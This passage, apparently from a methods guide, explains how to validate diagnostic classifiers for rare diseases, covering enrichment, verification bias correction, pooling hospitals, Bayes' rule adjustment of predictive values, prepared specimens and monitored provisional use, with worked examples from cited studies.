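The soundest design enrolls everyone doctors suspect of having the disease, in order of arrival, and tests each person with both the classifier and the reference standard. Severity, alternative diagnoses and prevalence then match those in the clinic, and the team can calculate every accuracy measure directly from the two-by-two table.

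The drawback is that the cohort must be large. Holtman and colleagues give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut symptoms. A cohort of 6,146 such children would contain about 61 cases. If the test flagged 49 of them, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 90%. To get this imprecise estimate, researchers would have to establish the true condition of more than 6,000 children who do not have the disease.

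The number of cases also varies by chance. At a prevalence of 1%, a team that tests 10,000 people expects 100 cases but has only about an even chance of finding that many. To be 90% sure of finding at least 100, the team needs to test about 11,300 people. Holtman and colleagues suggest checking the prevalence during the study and adjusting the sample size. This is safe as long as nobody looks at the classifier's accuracy while deciding.

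#### Recruiting more people at high risk

A team can find cases faster by recruiting more heavily from a group where the disease is more common. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have an eye disease, including 4% of the oldest fifth and 0.25% of everyone else. A random 3,000 patients would include about 30 cases, while 2,000 older and 1,000 younger patients would include about 82.

The team then has to weight each group's sensitivity by its share of the clinic's cases, here 80% for the older group and 20% for the younger. If the classifier detects 90% of the older cases, the overall sensitivity is 72% plus whatever the younger group contributes, so it lies between 72% and 92%. Only two or three of the 82 cases come from the younger group, too few to narrow the range much. Holtman and colleagues warn that the design relies on the test working about equally well in both groups. Evidence of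 this is often lacking, and some tests are more sensitive where the disease is more common.

#### Sampling cases and non-cases separately

The quickest way to get cases is to start with people who already have the diagnosis and choose the non-cases separately. A specialist hospital may have hundreds of cases on file. But as the earlier comparisons of study designs showed, cases and non-cases chosen this way are often too easy to tell apart. Holtman and colleagues recommend this design as an early check. A classifier that does badly on these easy patients is probably not worth pursuing, but one that does well still needs a more rigorous test.

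A safer version starts with a group of people suspected of having the disease, all of whom have had the reference standard, and takes every case and a random sample of the non-cases. In a study of adults with acute coughs, for example, researchers stored blood from everyone and later measured a marker of inflammation in 100 people with pneumonia and 100 without it. They could also calculate predictive values because they knew the prevalence in the whole group. This version requires fewer runs of the classifier but just as many reference tests, so it suits classifiers whose input is expensive to prepare, such as DNA sequences from stool, better than software that reads existing scans.

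#### Verifying only some patients

For most software, the reference standard is the expensive part of the test, so a team can run the classifier on everyone and verify all the positive results but only a random sample of the negative ones. If it verified only the positives, it would find no false negatives, and sensitivity would appear to be 100% for any classifier that found at least one case.

Checking a sample of the negatives solves the problem only if the analysis accounts for the sampling. Otherwise the result suffers from verification bias, which is distortion that occurs when the classifier's output influences who gets the reference standard. In *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a made-up program that searches health records for people with a disease. The program flags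 100 of 1,100 patients and clears the other 1,000. Reviewers then read 50 charts from each group.

| | Disease (charts read) | No disease (charts read) | Patients per chart read | Disease (estimated, all patients) | No disease (estimated, all patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 1 | 100 / 50 = 2 | 98 | 2 |
| Cleared | 3 | 47 | 1,000 / 50 = 20 | 60 | 940 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | | 158 | 942 |

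From the charts alone, the sensitivity appears to be 49 / 52, or 0.942. But each chart from the cleared group represents 20 patients, so the three missed cases represent 60. The corrected sensitivity is 98 / 158, or 0.620. Specificity rises slightly, from 0.979 to 0.998. The predictive values do not change, because each one uses only the flagged or only the cleared patients. The same correction as a formula, with f for the share of all patients whom the program flags, is

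sensitivity = PPV × f / [PPV × f + (1 − NPV) × (1 − f)]

where PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values. Here that is 0.98 × 0.091 / (0.98 × 0.091 + 0.06 × 0.909) = 0.62.

In the example, Bhasin and colleagues give the true prevalence as 0.091, but that is the share of patients flagged. Their table implies a prevalence of 158 / 1,100, or 14.4%. They also give an interval of 0.553 to 0.683 for the corrected sensitivity, which is much too narrow because the 60 missed cases are extrapolated from only three found in chart review. Their interval for the negative predictive value, 0.838 to 0.979, corresponds to 21 to 162 missed cases, or a sensitivity between about 38% and 82%. To get a sensitivity interval close to the printed one, reviewers would have to read about 500 charts from the cleared group.

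The weighting is valid only if the team chose the negatives at random. If doctors decided whom to investigate, they probably chose the patients who looked most ill, and the weights will be wrong.

A hospital that only wants to know whether a new classifier is better than its current one can save more work by running both on everyone and verifying only the patients that at least one of them flags. Suppose the new classifier finds 80 cases and the old one 60. The total number of cases is unknown because both classifiers may have missed some, but it is the denominator of both sensitivities, so the new classifier's sensitivity is 80 / 60 = 1.33 times the old one's. The hospital still doesn't know either sensitivity by itself.

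#### Pooling hospitals and waiting

Riley and colleagues suggest combining records from several hospitals, or patients' data from several studies, when one source is too small. Ten hospitals with 14 cases each would supply the 140 needed to validate a classifier with 90% sensitivity. Each hospital should also supply its own non-cases, so that a patient's hospital doesn't indicate the diagnosis.

Pooled sensitivity can hide a classifier's poor performance at one hospital. If sensitivity is 95% at nine hospitals and 45% at the tenth, and each has the same number of cases, the pooled figure is 90%. Fourteen cases from the tenth hospital would usually reveal a drop that large, but not a moderate one, since even detecting all 14 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 77%.

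Another option is to wait for more cases. A clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year, 1% of whom have the disease, will take about seven years to collect 139 cases, while ten such clinics together will take about eight months. The team should fix the number of cases in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good tends to overstate the classifier's accuracy.

Old records can shorten the wait for cases. But according to Holtman and colleagues, routine records often do not show which patients doctors suspected of having the disease, so a team cannot reconstruct the group in which it would use the classifier. Tests are also missing for reasons nobody wrote down, and some recorded diagnoses are wrong.

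### From an enriched test set to the clinic

An enriched test set has a larger share of cases than the clinic. The team can still measure sensitivity and specificity on it, but the predictive values and the accuracy apply only to the artificial mixture. Bayes' rule converts the results to the clinic's prevalence, p:

positive predictive value = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

negative predictive value = Sp × (1 − p) / [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

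Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 cases and clears 95 of 100 non-cases.

| Setting | Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched test set | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Specialist clinic | 20% | 82% | 97% |
| General clinic | 5% | 49% | 99.4% |
| Screening | 1% | 15% | 99.9% |

At low prevalence, this calculation is useful only if the specificity estimate is very precise. If the classifier correctly identifies 95 of 100 non-cases, the exact confidence interval for specificity runs from 89% to 98%, so at a prevalence of 1% the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 7% to 36%. An enriched set should therefore contain far more non-cases than cases. Bayes' rule also assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same in the clinic, so it cannot correct for a test set whose cases are more severe than the clinic's.

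Predicted risks need a similar adjustment if the model learned them from an enriched set. The team converts each predicted risk to odds, multiplies by the odds of disease in the clinic, divides by the odds of disease in the enriched set, and converts the result back to a risk. A risk of 50% from a model built on equal numbers of cases and non-cases becomes 1% in a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease.

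#### Resetting the ratio to 1:70

Familial hypercholesterolaemia is an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol from birth and greatly raises the risk of heart disease. About one person in 250 has it, and most do not know. *Finding missed cases of familial hypercholesterolemia in health systems using machine learning* (Banda, Sarraju and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier, built at Stanford, that searches health records for people who may have the condition. Another health system, Geisinger, supplied 466 cases and 5,000 non-cases for external validation.

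They decided that this ratio would make the positive predictive value look too good. They wanted to use the classifier on patients with a raised risk of heart disease, and they expected about one in 70 of those patients to have the condition. So they drew 71 of the 466 cases at random, added 4,970 non-cases, scored the classifier and repeated the process ten times. The average positive predictive value was 85% and the average sensitivity was 68%.

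Their paper prints a specificity of 0.99, but at one case to 70 non-cases that would give a positive predictive value of only 49%. The reported 85% requires a specificity of about 99.8%. With that figure, Bayes' rule shows how much the ratio matters:

| Setting | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All the Geisinger data | 8.5% | 97% |
| Patients at raised risk (1:70) | 1.4% | 85% |
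| General population | 0.4% | 61% |

The last row assumes that the specificity stays the same. Resetting the ratio was right, but drawing 71 cases at a time was unnecessary, since Bayes' rule works with all 466 at once. The shortage was more serious in the Stanford test, where each test set contained only 17 cases. If the classifier finds 13 of 17, the exact confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 50% to 93%.

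### When almost no cases exist

Some diseases are too rare for any of these designs. Bacterial meningitis affects 0.7 to 0.9 people per 100,000 each year in Western countries, according to Holtman and colleagues, so collecting 139 cases in a year would require covering a population of about 17 million. Sampling known cases doesn't work well either, because the illness changes within hours and a test done after the diagnosis measures a different stage. The reference standard is a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine with a needle, and doctors prefer to avoid it in children who are probably well. A team studying such a disease has to use weaker evidence and describe it accurately.

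#### Prepared specimens

Laboratories can make positive specimens by adding the substance that a test detects to samples from people without the disease. In February 2020, when few American laboratories had samples from COVID-19 patients, the FDA's policy on emergency use recommended that laboratories try their swab tests on at least 30 prepared positives and 30 negatives. They made the positives by adding viral RNA or inactivated virus to leftover patient samples. Twenty of the positives were to contain only one to two times the smallest amount that the test could reliably detect.

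An experiment with prepared specimens shows that the chemistry works in real sample material, even when there is little virus. If a test detects 30 out of 30, the exact 95% confidence interval starts at 88%, but this interval is for the share of prepared specimens the test detects. The experiment leaves out patients whose swab picked up no virus or who were tested too late in the illness. A laboratory should report the result as agreement with prepared specimens and state that the sensitivity in patients is unknown.

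#### Simulated images

For scans, researchers can insert an artificial tumour into a healthy person's image, or train a program to generate images of the disease. Because they know what they inserted, they can find out how small or faint a tumour has to be before the classifier misses it. They can also insert the same tumours into images from an old scanner and a new one. If the classifier gives them lower scores on the new scanner, it may miss real tumours there too. In a test set with only non-cases, lower scores could look like an improvement because they would mean fewer false alarms.

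Generated images cannot measure a classifier's sensitivity to real disease. An artificial tumour may have sharper edges than a real one, or leave traces in the image that the classifier recognizes instead. Generated images also add no new patients. If a team produces 1,000 variations of ten real cases and the classifier flags every one, software that treats the images as separate people will report a lower confidence limit of 99.6% for sensitivity. But the evidence still comes from ten people, so the lower limit should be 69% at best.

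#### Provisional use with monitoring

If a hospital starts using a classifier before anyone has measured its sensitivity there, the safest way is to use it only in addition to ordinary care. A positive result then leads to an extra check, and a negative result changes nothing, so a patient whose disease the classifier misses gets the same care as before.

The hospital also has to record every case of the disease, however doctors found it, and look up the classifier's result for that patient. If it follows up only the positive results, it will repeat the verification bias described above. Checking a random sample of patients with negative results, or linking its records to a national disease register, can find cases that the hospital's doctors missed.

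It takes far fewer cases to detect a bad classifier than to confirm a good one. Suppose the hospital agrees in advance to stop if the classifier misses three or more of the first ten cases. A classifier with 50% sensitivity would fail this rule 95% of the time, and one with 90% sensitivity would fail it 7% of the time. Passing is much weaker evidence that a classifier is good, because one with 70% sensitivity would pass 38% of the time.
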